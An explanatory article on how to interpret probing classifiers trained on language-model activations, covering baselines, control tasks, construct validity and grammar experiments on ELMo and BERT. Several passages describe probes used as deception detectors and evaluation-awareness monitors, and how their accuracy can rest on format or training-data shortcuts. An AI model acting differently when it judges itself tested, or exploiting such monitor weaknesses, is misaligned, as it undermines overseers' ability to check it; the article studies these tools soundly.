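# How to assess the results of probing classifiers in neural language models

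## What is a probing experiment, and why is its accuracy hard to interpret?

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of a text from the internal activations of a language model. The language model stays fixed while they train the probe. The property may belong to a word, such as whether it is a noun or a verb, or to a whole statement, such as whether it is true. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count probes among the most widely used tools for analysing neural networks. When a probe predicts well, researchers commonly conclude that the language model represents the property. Most of the dispute about probes concerns this inference.

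### Language models and their activations

A language model assigns probabilities to words based on the surrounding words. Nearly all current language models are Transformers, a type of neural network. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes them for non-specialists. The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("unhappiness" may become "un", "h" and "appiness"), and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token and mixes in information from the surrounding text. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "bat", whose vector may at first carry features of both the animal and the sports equipment. If "baseball" came earlier in the text, later layers may remove the animal features. After the last layer, the model converts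 the result into probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts the model's weights to improve these predictions, without using labels for grammatical categories such as nouns.

A model's activations are the numbers its layers compute as it processes an input. The vector for a word or text at a given layer is the model's representation of it at that layer. A vector counts as a representation in this sense whether or not it contains any information of interest.

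Researchers worked out most of the probing method on two models from 2018, ELMo and BERT. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, which predates the dominance of the Transformer. It combines a network that processes the sentence from left to right with one that processes it from right to left, each with two layers. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a Transformer that was trained to fill in hidden words from the context on both sides. Its two versions have 12 and 24 layers and give each token a vector of 768 and 1,024 numbers, respectively. Both models are much smaller than Llama-3.3-70B, a common subject of recent probing work, which has 80 layers and about 200 times as many weights as the larger BERT.

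### One experiment, step by step

Part-of-speech tagging labels each word in a sentence as a singular noun, a plural noun, a base-form verb and so on. The label can depend on context, as with "play", which is a verb in "they play chess" and a noun in "they saw a play". In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo for parts of speech using the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences in which every word has one of 45 tags.

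The experimenter first freezes the language model's weights so that they cannot adapt to the new task, then runs each sentence through the model and stores one vector per word from a chosen layer. In ELMo's first layer, that vector has 1,024 numbers, 512 from each reading direction. If a model splits words into pieces, the experimenter needs a rule for getting one vector per word. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, use the vector of the last piece. The experimenter then pairs each vector with the treebank's tag for that word and trains a classifier on the pairs. Hewitt and Liang used pairs from 39,832 sentences. Finally, the experimenter runs the classifier on vectors from sentences outside its training data and counts how often its tags match the treebank's. Hewitt and Liang's simplest probe got 97.2% right.

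In this procedure, only the probe, not the language model, is trained on tags. The probe takes vectors rather than words as input, but the difficulty of interpreting its accuracy starts with the large number of tags it is trained on.

### Kinds of probe and kinds of score

The simplest probe was linear. For a representation h it computes softmax(A·h + b), where A is a table of weights, b is a list of constants, and softmax turns the resulting scores into a probability for each tag. Each tag's score is its own weighted sum of the 1,024 numbers in h, plus a constant, and the probe predicts the tag with the highest total. The probe has about 46,000 weights. Köhn (2015) proved in *What's in an Embedding?* that a classifier of this kind divides the space of vectors into convex regions, one for each class. High accuracy therefore means that most of the vectors for plural nouns, for example, lie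 in the same region.

A multilayer probe, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), adds an intermediate step and computes softmax(W2·ReLU(W1·h)), where W1 and W2 are tables of weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It can draw curved and broken boundaries that a linear probe cannot. With 1,000 intermediate units, Hewitt and Liang's default, it has more than a million weights.

Many recent studies build a linear probe in a simpler way. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) averaged the activations for two contrasting kinds of example and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space, and a new text scores high if its activations point in that direction.

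Accuracy is the share of held-out examples for which the probe gives the correct label the highest probability. Confidence does not affect it, so a probability of 0.51 for the correct label counts the same as 0.99. Cross-entropy is the average, over examples, of minus the logarithm of the probability the probe gave the correct label, so it takes confidence into account. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 for the correct label gives a cross-entropy of 0.11 for that example, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. Researchers usually train probes by minimising cross-entropy, even when they report only accuracy.

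For properties with two values, such as true and false, many papers report AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.1. Of the four pairs of a true and a false statement, three are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a value near zero means the probe ranks almost every pair backwards. AUROC is convenient for comparison because it doesn't require a cut-off between "true" and "false", but a monitor in actual use needs one.

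### A short history

Probing began with word vectors that are the same in every context. In 2015 Köhn trained linear classifiers to recover part of speech, case, gender, number and tense from such vectors across seven languages, while Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, used regression to recover database facts such as a country's population. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes how the method took a stable form between 2016 and 2018, as several groups probed sentence vectors and translation systems. Researchers then began to probe ELMo and BERT. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review of work on syntax, coded the outcomes of 147 probing studies and found that 85% reported success. This rate is evidence that language models learn syntax, but it also raises the question of how easily probing succeeds.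 More recent work has moved towards properties that matter for oversight. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that linear probes trained by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in 2025 detected deception with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on held-out cases. In the same year Nguyen and colleagues probed Llama-3.3-70B for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Work on grammar also continues. Li and Subramani repeated one experiment on 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B.

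### What the score depends on

Belinkov's notation makes it easier to see how many things go into a single number. The table sets it beside Hewitt and Liang's experiment.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the tagging experiment |
|---|---|---|
| f | the model under study | ELMo |
| D_O | the original dataset, on which f was trained | 5.5 billion words of text |
| f_l(x) | the representation of input x at layer l | one vector per word, from layer 1 |
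| z | the property | one of 45 parts of speech |
| D_P | the probing dataset: inputs with their values of z | the Penn Treebank |
| g | the probe, which maps f_l(x) to a prediction of z | a linear classifier |
| PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P) | the score | 97.2% accuracy |

All four arguments of PERF can change the result. The choice of probe g hardly matters for tagging, where Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 97.2% and their multilayer probe scored 97.3%. It matters a lot for predicting which other word in the sentence each word depends on grammatically. With the same ELMo model, a bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words, scored 89.0% on this task, and a probe with two intermediate layers scored 93.9%.

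The model and the layer also affect a probe's accuracy. Peters and colleagues trained linear taggers on ELMo's first and second layers and got 97.3% and 96.8%. On CoVe, whose vectors come from a translation system, they got 93.3% and 92.8%. The four-point difference may not come from ELMo's design, because CoVe was also trained on different and scarcer data: sentences paired with translations. Belinkov warns that most comparisons between models mix the effect of the model, f, with that of its training data, D_O. Li and Subramani came closer to separating the two by probing a single model at successive stages of its training. Their probes for a word's base form ("walk" for "walked") did best on the early stages and tended to get worse as training continued.

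The choice of probing dataset, D_P, changes the results most. Nguyen and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B with six different training sets and chose the best layer for each; the AUROCs ranged from 0.642 to 0.829 on the same test. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which compares eight linear probes for truth, lies and deception, identifies the make-up of the training data as the biggest difference between them. In an extreme case from *The Truth Was Never Gone*, truth probes trained only on compliant contexts scored an AUROC near zero at the model's final layer, while probes trained on a mixture of compliant and deceptive contexts scored 1.000 there. From the first result alone, a researcher might have concluded that the model no longer represented the truth.

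Belinkov asks the reader to imagine a probing experiment that yields an accuracy of 87.8%. Whether that is high or low depends on what it is compared with. For part-of-speech tagging on ELMo, it would be almost ten points below what a linear probe achieves. For grammatical dependencies, it would be close to the bilinear probe's 89.0%. For a yes-or-no property that holds in 95% of the examples, it would be worse than always answering "yes". Even a favourable comparison does not show why the probe succeeded.

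### Four explanations of a high score

Suppose, then, that a probe does score high. At least four explanations are available, and one score may owe something to each of them.

**The model learned the property.** A network trained to predict the next word can predict better by separating nouns from verbs, because different words follow them. On this account, the vectors already contain the distinction and the probe only reads it. Peters and colleagues interpreted their tagging result this way because a linear classifier adds very little capacity of its own. Even where they are right, the model may not use the information the probe reads. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) found across 32 models that probing results for syntax failed to predict how well the models handle syntax.

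**The probe learned the property.** Hewitt's blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, about his 2019 paper with Liang, describes a toy language with three parts of speech, Q, R and S, and a model that emits only two symbols, M and N, so it cannot distinguish all three. Real vectors usually also reveal which word they stand for. If the toy model's output did too, the probe could memorise from its training labels which words are R and which are S, and its score would not show that the model treats them alike. A linear probe with 46,000 weights has some capacity to memorise, and a multilayer probe with a million has much more. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks, which give each word a random label, to measure this effect.

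**The input already reveals the property.** The same post points out that nobody credits a camera with learning to recognise objects just because a neural network can label its photographs. The photograph preserves the scene, and the network recognises the objects. A sentence likewise contains the information needed to tag it, and so does any vector that preserves the sentence, even one from a network with random weights. Often the word alone is nearly enough. Köhn estimated an upper limit on a classifier's accuracy by giving each word its most frequent label, which fails only for words like "put", whose tense depends on context, and for words missing from the training data. Classifiers using his better word vectors came close to that limit. Restricting the probe's size does not rule out this explanation, since a small probe can also succeed when the input makes the task easy.

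**The dataset contains a shortcut.** A probe will use any feature that separates the labels in its training data, whether its designers intended it or not. Nguyen and colleagues checked for shortcuts in their probe for evaluation awareness. It had an AUROC of 0.816, against 0.584 for a classifier using only prompt length, 0.598 for one using only the number of special characters and 0.517 for random directions. They concluded that the probe had found a meaningful feature. But they also noticed that the prompts it classed as tests often had more structure or formatting, and that it rated ordinary users' maths questions as test-like when they resembled benchmark problems. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, then varied prompts' format separately from their purpose and found such probes highly sensitive to format. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*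 (2026) later built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that match in style, length and topic and differ only in wording that suggests a test or real use. This removes format and length as cues, but a probe that only detected mentions of a benchmark could separate many of those pairs just as well.

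## Which conclusions can a probing result support?

Early probing studies drew different conclusions from high accuracy. According to Belinkov, some researchers took it to mean that a model's representations were good, and others that the information in them was readable or extractable, often without defining these words. A few took it to show how the model performs its own task. Barez and colleagues still urge researchers to think carefully about what they can conclude from the mere presence of information in a network.

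### Six claims, from weakest to strongest

The table orders the usual conclusions by the strength of their claims about the model, using part of speech in BERT as the example. The verb "represents" in the last row has the stricter sense used in cognitive science.

| Claim | For part of speech in BERT | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The property is decodable | Some probe in a stated family predicts the tag from BERT's vectors better than always guessing the commonest tag | On new sentences, no probe in the family beats that guess |
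| The representation adds something to a baseline | The vector helps even when the probe already has the word itself | A probe with the word and the vector does no better than one with the word alone |
| The property is easy to extract | A linear probe or a small training set is enough | Only large probes or large training sets succeed |
| The probe tracks the property and not a correlate | The probe responds to part of speech and not, say, to word endings | The probe follows the ending when the ending and the part of speech come apart |
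| The model uses the property | BERT's output depends on what the vectors carry about part of speech | Removing that information, and no other, leaves the output unchanged |
| The model represents the property | A vector can stand for "verb" when the word is a noun, and BERT then processes the word as a verb | Changing the vector from "noun" to "verb" does not make BERT treat the word as a verb |

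Decodability is a statistical relation between vectors and labels. Information theory measures such relations with mutual information, I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h), where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z, and H(Z|h) is the uncertainty that remains once the vector h is known. Mutual information is common. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age even if no part of the tree uses it.

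A probe may decode a property only because the property can be predicted from the input text itself. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) probed five Qwen2.5 models for whether ten sampled answers to a question would disagree in meaning. The probes used the vector of the prompt's last token, before the model had generated anything. For one model and one set of factual questions, a probe on the first layer reached an AUROC of 0.864, while a classifier given only the question's word counts reached 0.882. At the layer where each probe first became informative, it failed to beat the word-count classifier in 12 of 24 combinations of model and question set, including 9 of the 11 factual ones. On grade-school arithmetic, the probes did better than the word counts, for example 0.708 against 0.495. Failing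 to beat this baseline doesn't quite prove that the vector adds nothing, since the vector and the word counts may carry different information. Training a probe on both would show whether the vector adds anything.

A representation may also add information in a form that is hard to extract. Suppose a vector encodes two yes-or-no features, and the property of interest is whether they agree. The vector determines the property, but no linear probe classifies all four combinations correctly. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, mention an extreme case that neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina", the counterpart of Hewitt's camera. How easily information can be extracted therefore depends on the probe family. Usable information makes this explicit by measuring only the information that probes in a stated family can extract.

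An easily extracted property may still not be the one the researcher had in mind. In *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, Gessell, Geib and De Brigard imagine a neuroscientist who trains a classifier to tell brain activity for living things from activity for non-living things. After her labels are lost, a colleague notices that the pictures divide into small and large things and trains a classifier for size. It is equally successful because every living thing in the set happens to be small. The same activity patterns now seem to represent two different categories. Gessell and colleagues agree that the right practical response is to add large living things to the set, though some further category will always fit the data equally well. The objection that another category will always fit is correct, but it does little to undermine any particular probe, because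 each new dataset rules out the alternatives that someone had reason to suspect.

Such a rival turned up in work on truth. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, reports that Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on six sets of true and false statements. The probes were between 72% and 97% accurate, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, in some cases to below chance. Yetman replies that the vectors still carried information about truth, if only through something correlated with it. This reply supports the claim that truth was decodable on the original statements, but not the claim that the probes tracked truth.

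Even when a probe tracks the right property, the model may not use the information that the probe decodes. Ivanova and colleagues cite an experiment in which probes decoded a property that the experimenters had planted at random in half of the inputs, where it could not have helped with the task. Yetman compares this to a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the streets and the ink available at the printing works, although a driver uses only the information about the streets. The obvious way to test whether a model uses the information is to remove it and see whether the output changes. An unchanged output is not conclusive, because another part of the model may supply the same information.

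Finally, showing that a model uses information does not show that it represents anything in the strict sense, because a representation must be capable of being wrong. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) describes a terminology in which information is always true while a representation may be false. Saying that a model mistook a noun for a verb, or a real conversation for a test, implies that one of its states represented something false. Probe accuracy is a poor guide to such errors. If BERT treats a noun as a verb, a probe that reads BERT faithfully will output "verb", and the score will count this as a mistake by the probe.

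A stronger claim does not always imply all the weaker ones. A model could use a property that its vectors encode in a form no linear probe can decode. It could also use part of speech in cases where a probe could predict the tag from the word alone.

### Which claim a study needs

Ivanova and colleagues distinguish five possible goals of probing studies and argue that the goal should determine the choice of probe. Some studies only test whether anything in the activations predicts a feature, as when researchers try to recover the sizes of objects from a model trained only on text. For this goal, the probe can be as powerful as the experimenter likes, but the result supports only the conclusion that the feature can be decoded from the activations.

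Other studies compare two sets of features, such as two theories of grammar, to find out which better matches how the model organises information. Ivanova and colleagues recommend reversing the probe for this purpose, so that it predicts activations from features. Two sets may be equally decodable from the activations even though one explains much more of the variation in them. The comparison is fair only if the sets are about equally rich. For example, a list of every letter in a sentence would predict activations better than the sentence's grammatical labels do, but would explain very little about how the model organises information.

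A probe can also guide an intervention by locating the activity to remove or alter. Nobody has shown systematically that simple probes are better at finding the activity that matters. If the goal is to learn whether later layers could use a feature, the probe should imitate what those layers can do. Many researchers choose a linear probe for this reason, but most transformations between layers are non-linear, so a linear probe is at best a rough imitation.

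The remaining goal is to discover structure, for instance to find out whether object classes become easier to separate with a straight boundary in deeper layers of an image-recognition network. In such a study, the form of the probe is the hypothesis, and a simpler form makes the finding more interesting.

### Harding's criteria and the word "waltzes"

The strongest claims in the table need a test beyond the probe's score. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes a test for each of three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science. Under these criteria, a model's activations represent a property if they bear information about it (Information), the model uses that information to perform its task (Use), and an activation vector could in principle misrepresent the property for some input (Misrepresentation).

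Harding illustrates the three criteria with an invented case. BERT, further trained to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher suggests that BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can use the criteria to test this suggestion in a series of experiments on one layer of the model.

For Information, the researcher trains a probe to predict part of speech and measures its cross-entropy on new sentences. On average, cross-entropy cannot be lower than H(Z|h), so the mutual information is at least H(Z) minus the cross-entropy. If nouns and verbs were the only classes and equally common, H(Z) would be 0.69 nats. A probe with a cross-entropy of 0.11 nats would then show that the vectors carry at least 0.58 nats of information about part of speech.

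To test Use, the researcher takes sentences that BERT judges correctly and whose grammaticality depends on whether some word is a noun or a verb. She alters the vectors so that probes for part of speech become less certain, while probes for other properties, such as number, keep the same predictions. BERT's judgements should then get worse in a way that fits the property. For example, before the change, a model might continue "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If the change removes information about number, both probabilities should move towards 50%. A switch to "was" at 99% would also change the output, but would not be evidence that the model uses number.

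To test Misrepresentation, the researcher returns to the failure and changes the vector so that the probes' predictions for "waltzes" move towards "noun", again leaving other properties unchanged. BERT should then give the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical. If it does not, the explanation fails for that layer. The explanation would also be doubtful if the probes had already predicted "noun" before the change, because there would be hardly anything to correct.

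No real experiment fully meets these conditions. Nobody knows exactly how BERT's later layers read part of speech, so Harding uses a set of successful probes as a substitute for those layers, and suggests keeping the probes linear and as small as possible. It is also impossible to check every other property that an intervention might disturb. Harding therefore treats the conditions as an ideal and holds that experiments can support a claim to different degrees.

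Yetman accepts most of this but rejects the third criterion. A driver who reads an accurate map with the compass reversed will reliably get lost, and one whose map is correct only about the highways will do well as long as she stays on them. Success therefore depends on how a system uses a representation as well as on whether the representation is accurate. This is a reason not to infer misrepresentation from failure alone. It is a weaker objection to the criterion, which requires only that error be possible, and Harding grants that an incorrect representation will usually, but not always, harm performance. In any case, researchers need the criterion if they want to say that a model is mistaken about something.

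### The same dispute over brain scans

Neuroscientists trained classifiers on brain activity more than a decade before anyone probed language models, and they have had much the same debate about what the results show. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) use the term "decoder's dictum" for inferring what the brain represents from the information that can be decoded from its activity. They argue that the dictum is false, even if information helps determine what a brain state represents, because researchers rarely know which information the classifier used.

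Their best evidence comes from the primary visual cortex, V1, where scientists understand fairly well how cells encode the orientation of lines. Classifiers can read orientation from scans of V1, even though the scanner averages activity over blocks of tissue too large to distinguish the columns of cells that encode it. The classifiers may rely on uneven sampling of the columns, a bias in how V1 maps the visual field, or responses to the edges of the stimulus. Classifiers also decode motion better from V1 than from the area called MT+, although most cells in MT+ encode the direction of motion and fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion. Ranking the two areas by decoding accuracy would therefore wrongly suggest that V1 is more specialized for motion.

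Researchers can record a language model's activations exactly and alter them at will, which removes part of this problem. The rest remains because exact measurement does not remove shortcuts from the data. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* decodes the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features in a simulation without measurement error. The decoding worked because the two systems map onto each other, so it did not show which one the simulated brain was using.

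### Construct validity

The general term for this issue in measurement theory is construct validity. A construct is an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety, and a test has construct validity if its scores vary with the construct they are meant to measure. Psychologists check that the construct's definition yields predictions, that different methods of measuring it agree, and that the scores don't follow some other attribute instead.

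Gautam (2026), in *Teaching and Critiquing Conceptualization and Operationalization in NLP*, observes that NLP researchers regularly invoke concepts such as "bias" and "reasoning" without defining them. Part of speech is relatively safe to probe for, because linguists have written detailed rules for assigning the tags. Deception and evaluation awareness have no comparable rules, so the results of a probe for either depend on what its designers assumed when they labelled the examples.

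Ghosh and colleagues compared three ways of measuring a model's confidence in its answers, which were asking the model, sampling several answers and probing. When they asked in three different formats, the correlations between the formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, below the minimum of 0.60 they had set in advance. The model stated a confidence of 90 or more in most of its answers, but it declined to answer in over a quarter of those cases once a wrong answer carried a penalty. Stated confidence was nearly unrelated to the other two measures. Those two agreed moderately with each other, but this is weaker support than it seems because the probe's labels came from the sampled answers. "Answer consistency" therefore describes what the probe predicts more accurately than "confidence" does.

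### How to read a failed probe

A probe's low accuracy is poor evidence that a model lacks the information, because the probe is usually much simpler than the model it reads. Yetman explains this with an analogy. If a child can follow the clues in a scavenger hunt, an adult surely can too, but an adult may succeed where the child fails. Early studies sometimes treated low accuracy as a sign that the information was absent, though one group that Belinkov quotes added that the property might be present but not in a useful form.

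When a linear probe fails, the information may still be there in a non-linear form, or the researcher may have described it in the wrong terms. Othello-GPT is a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. The first researchers to study it probed for whether each square was black, white or empty, and only non-linear probes succeeded. Nanda and colleagues then relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or empty from the perspective of the player about to move, and a linear probe worked. Whether a piece is black depends on both whether it is "mine" and whose turn it is, and a linear probe cannot combine those two features in the way the first labels required. When Nanda and colleagues altered the model's vectors to turn a piece from "yours" to "mine", its predicted moves changed to fit the new board. Using only linear probes for black and white would therefore have missed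 information that the model was using.

A probe may also fail because the researcher chose the wrong layer or token. In the experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, one model's probes for arithmetic questions passed the threshold for being informative only at layer 17 of 28. Before the first layer, the vector of the prompt's last token depends only on that token, so a probe there should score close to 0.5, which the study used as a check. The word-count classifier's scores of up to 0.889 show that the prompt did contain the information, but at that point it was in the vectors of other tokens.

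Too little data can cause a probe to fail, or can hide a failure. One probe in the same study scored 0.708 on 16 examples and 0.33 on another 12, and Ghosh and colleagues advise treating its results as noise.

It is reasonable to conclude that a property is absent from the vectors only after several kinds of probe have failed to find it across layers and tokens. The conclusion is more convincing if the same set-up, with the same amount of data, succeeds on a similarly difficult property that the vectors are known to encode. Yetman regards the failure of every attempted probe as strong evidence of absence, though later work could overturn it.

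### Relative claims and linguistic competence

Belinkov concludes that absolute claims about the quality of a representation are hard to defend, but that better controls and metrics now support relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another. Relative claims are easier to defend because a comparison holds much of the experiment fixed. If researchers test two layers with the same probe, labels and sentences, a shortcut in the dataset that helps both equally cannot explain the difference between them. However, the shortcut may be easier to read from one layer, and rankings can change with the measure. Belinkov notes that a ranking of models that holds across several probes may reverse once researchers subtract what the probes can achieve by memorising. The example of V1 and MT+ also shows that the place where a classifier reads a property most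 easily is not necessarily the place where the system uses it most.

Linguists have a more ambitious use for probes, which is to study competence. Competence is a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, while performance is what the speaker actually says and understands. Behaviour alone does not reveal competence. In Yetman's example, a driver who reaches a school from an unfamiliar starting point may have a mental map, or may just have a habit of turning right. Probes seem to offer a way around this difficulty because they examine a system's internal representations.

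Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, argues that experiments on language models could constrain theories of human competence and of how children acquire it, provided that researchers control what the models learn from and intervene on their internal states. ELMo learned from far more words than any child hears, so finding parts of speech in its vectors with a probe is weak evidence about whether a child could learn them without innate grammatical knowledge. The same finding in a model trained on about as much speech as a child hears would be relevant to that question if researchers also showed, by intervening, that the model used these categories to produce or judge sentences.

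## What should probe accuracy be compared with?

A baseline is the score of a method that does not use the vectors being studied, such as always guessing the most common label. Each baseline tests a different alternative explanation for a high score, so a study may need several. An upper bound helps interpret a low score, which may only mean that the task is hard or the labels are unreliable.

| Comparison | Rival explanation it tests |
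|---|---|
| Always guessing the commonest label | One label is so common that guessing works |
| A classifier that receives only prompt length or word counts | Simple features of the text separate the classes |
| Static word vectors, or each word's most frequent label | The word settles the label without its context |
| The same network with random weights | Any network of this design preserves enough of the input |
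| The model's own answer to a direct question | The probe reads only what the output would reveal anyway |
| Human annotators or a dedicated system | A low score reflects the task and not the model |

### Guessing the label

In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied how language models assign responsibility and blame for harm in short stories. They trained linear probes on five models to predict, for example, whether a character had acted intentionally. The right answer was "yes" for 70.8% of the questions, so a probe that always predicted "yes" would have an accuracy of 70.8%. They therefore reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on the "yes" cases and on the "no" cases. A probe that always predicts "yes" gets 100% of the "yes" cases right and 0% of the "no" cases, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

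The right baseline for a probe can be higher than chance. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on four models with two to eight billion weights to predict whether the answer to a medical question was correct. They also trained probes on shuffled labels, which leave nothing to learn. Averaged over all layers, these shuffled probes had an AUROC of 0.488, close to the chance level of 0.5. But the paper's main results come from each probe's best layer, and the best layers of the shuffled probes averaged about 0.56, with a maximum of 0.622. With a dozen or more layers to choose from, one usually does well by luck. A study that picks the best layer on its test data should do the same for the shuffled probes and compare the two results.

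Shuffling the labels breaks their link to the text as well as to the vectors, so it cannot show whether the text alone would have been enough to predict the labels.

### The text without the model

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, probed Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, for whether a prompt called for reasoning or for recalling a fact. The experiment first compared competition maths problems with questions about little-known facts. A classifier given only the number of tokens in the prompt was right about 96.5% of the time, because the maths problems were longer. Pairing each problem with a recall question of nearly the same length left just 20 examples. Nabi then added a second source of prompts for each class and matched lengths in bins of ten tokens, which gave 200 prompts of each kind. After this matching, accuracy from length alone fell to 64.75%, still above the 50% expected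 by chance.

The words in the prompts could still explain the probe's accuracy. Nabi trained a text classifier on TF-IDF features, which are word counts that give more weight to rarer words. It reached an accuracy of 96.0% and an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 99.75% and 1.000 for the best probe. On 400 prompts, that is 16 errors compared with one. Nabi treats this as a central limitation and claims only that the model separates these particular groups of prompts. Yet Nabi also infers that the model's vectors carry more information for separating the groups than the vocabulary does, and a difference of 15 prompts is weak evidence for that. TF-IDF ignores word order, so a somewhat better text classifier might close the gap.

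The text baseline also changes how to interpret the study's main result. Nabi compared the model with a version trained further with reinforcement learning. The direction that best separated the two classes had rotated a long way (the average cosine similarity between old and new was 0.453, where 1 means no change), yet new probes still reached an AUROC of 1.000. Nabi concludes that the information survived while its geometry changed. But if vocabulary alone is nearly enough to tell the classes apart, new probes would succeed on almost any network that keeps track of the words in its input, so the survival of the information is weak evidence about reasoning.

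Yu and colleagues used a similar control. Their text classifier used counts of three- to five-character sequences in the story. For the constructed stories, they tested both the classifier and the probes on types of event absent from the training data. The probes did better than the classifier at most layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They do not report the same for the two smallest models, and they acknowledge that the probes did not do better in every model and layer.

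This text classifier received only the story, while the language model's input also included the question, which named the person to be judged. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike without knowing that there are workers inside the target building, but the soldier who carries it out does know. Without the question, the classifier had to make the same prediction about foreknowledge for both men. Part of the probes' lead on stories like this may come from that difference in input. A text baseline should receive everything that the model received.

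Text baselines can also reveal patterns that researchers accidentally introduced when making their data. Mishra and colleagues took 500 questions from a medical exam, paired each with a correct and a wrong answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite every pair in four styles, from textbook prose to internet slang. Claude tended to make the correct answers longer. A classifier that only counted words reached AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.77 on the rewritten items, depending on the style.

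Mishra and colleagues then trained new probes on the original exam answers, where word counts scored 0.52. These probes averaged 0.653, compared with 0.775 on the textbook-style rewrites. The researchers conclude that the probes were not just measuring length, and the gap between 0.653 and 0.52 supports this. But the drop of 0.12 from the rewrites suggests that rewriting had made the task easier. Results on a second medical exam suggest the same. Probes trained on the rewritten items scored about 0.56 on that exam's original answers and about the same when Claude rewrote only the questions, but 0.727 when Claude rewrote the answers too.

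### The word without its context

For properties of single words, the most informative baseline is often a prediction from the word alone. In the Penn Treebank, giving each word its most frequent tag in the training data is right 89.9% of the time. If a probe on a contextual model has 97% accuracy, only about seven points therefore come from information beyond the word's identity. This kind of score was an upper limit for Köhn's static vectors, but it is a baseline for ELMo or BERT because their vectors for a word like "play" can differ between uses.

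Researchers can also train a probe on static word vectors. These can come from a separate system such as fastText, which some researchers have compared with BERT, or from the model's own embedding layer, which assigns vectors to words before using any context. Using the embedding layer keeps the vocabulary and training data the same, so the comparison isolates what the later layers add.

However, static vectors contain more than the word's identity. In a trained embedding layer, words with similar uses have similar vectors, so a probe that has learned the tag of "dog" can guess the tag of a rarer noun. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, measured this effect by comparing trained word vectors with random ones. With all the training data, tagging accuracy was almost the same for trained vectors (90.6%) and random ones (90.2%), because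 the probe could memorise each random vector's tag. With 1% of the data, accuracy was 89.7% for trained vectors and 79.1% for random ones. A baseline of random word vectors therefore tests whether the word's identity is enough, while a baseline of trained vectors also accounts for general knowledge about the word.

### The network without training

Zhang and Bowman mainly studied what different kinds of training teach a network about grammar. They used LSTMs, the kind of recurrent network inside ELMo, which read a sentence word by word and update a vector at each step. They trained some to predict the next or previous word, as language models do, and others to translate English into German, to produce the neighbouring sentences or to reproduce their input. All the trained networks used the same kind of news text, in controlled amounts. For comparison, one network kept its random initial weights.

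Zhang and Bowman trained probes with 1,000 intermediate units on each network's vectors for two tasks, part-of-speech tagging and supertagging. A supertag describes how a word combines with the words around it, for example as a verb that still needs an object, and their data contains 1,327 different supertags. They then repeated the experiments with 10% and 1% (about 400) of the probes' training sentences.

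The table gives accuracies in per cent for the better of each network's two layers. The language model is the one trained on 63 million sentences.

| Task | Probe's training data | Each word's most frequent tag | Untrained network | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.9 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.1 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
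| Supertags | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertags | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

When the probe was trained on all the data, the untrained network was only about three points behind the language model at predicting parts of speech. It also beat the networks trained to reproduce 63 million sentences, which reached 91.8% at best. When the probe had only 1% of the data, the untrained network fell 20 points behind the language model and did worse than simply giving each word its most frequent tag.

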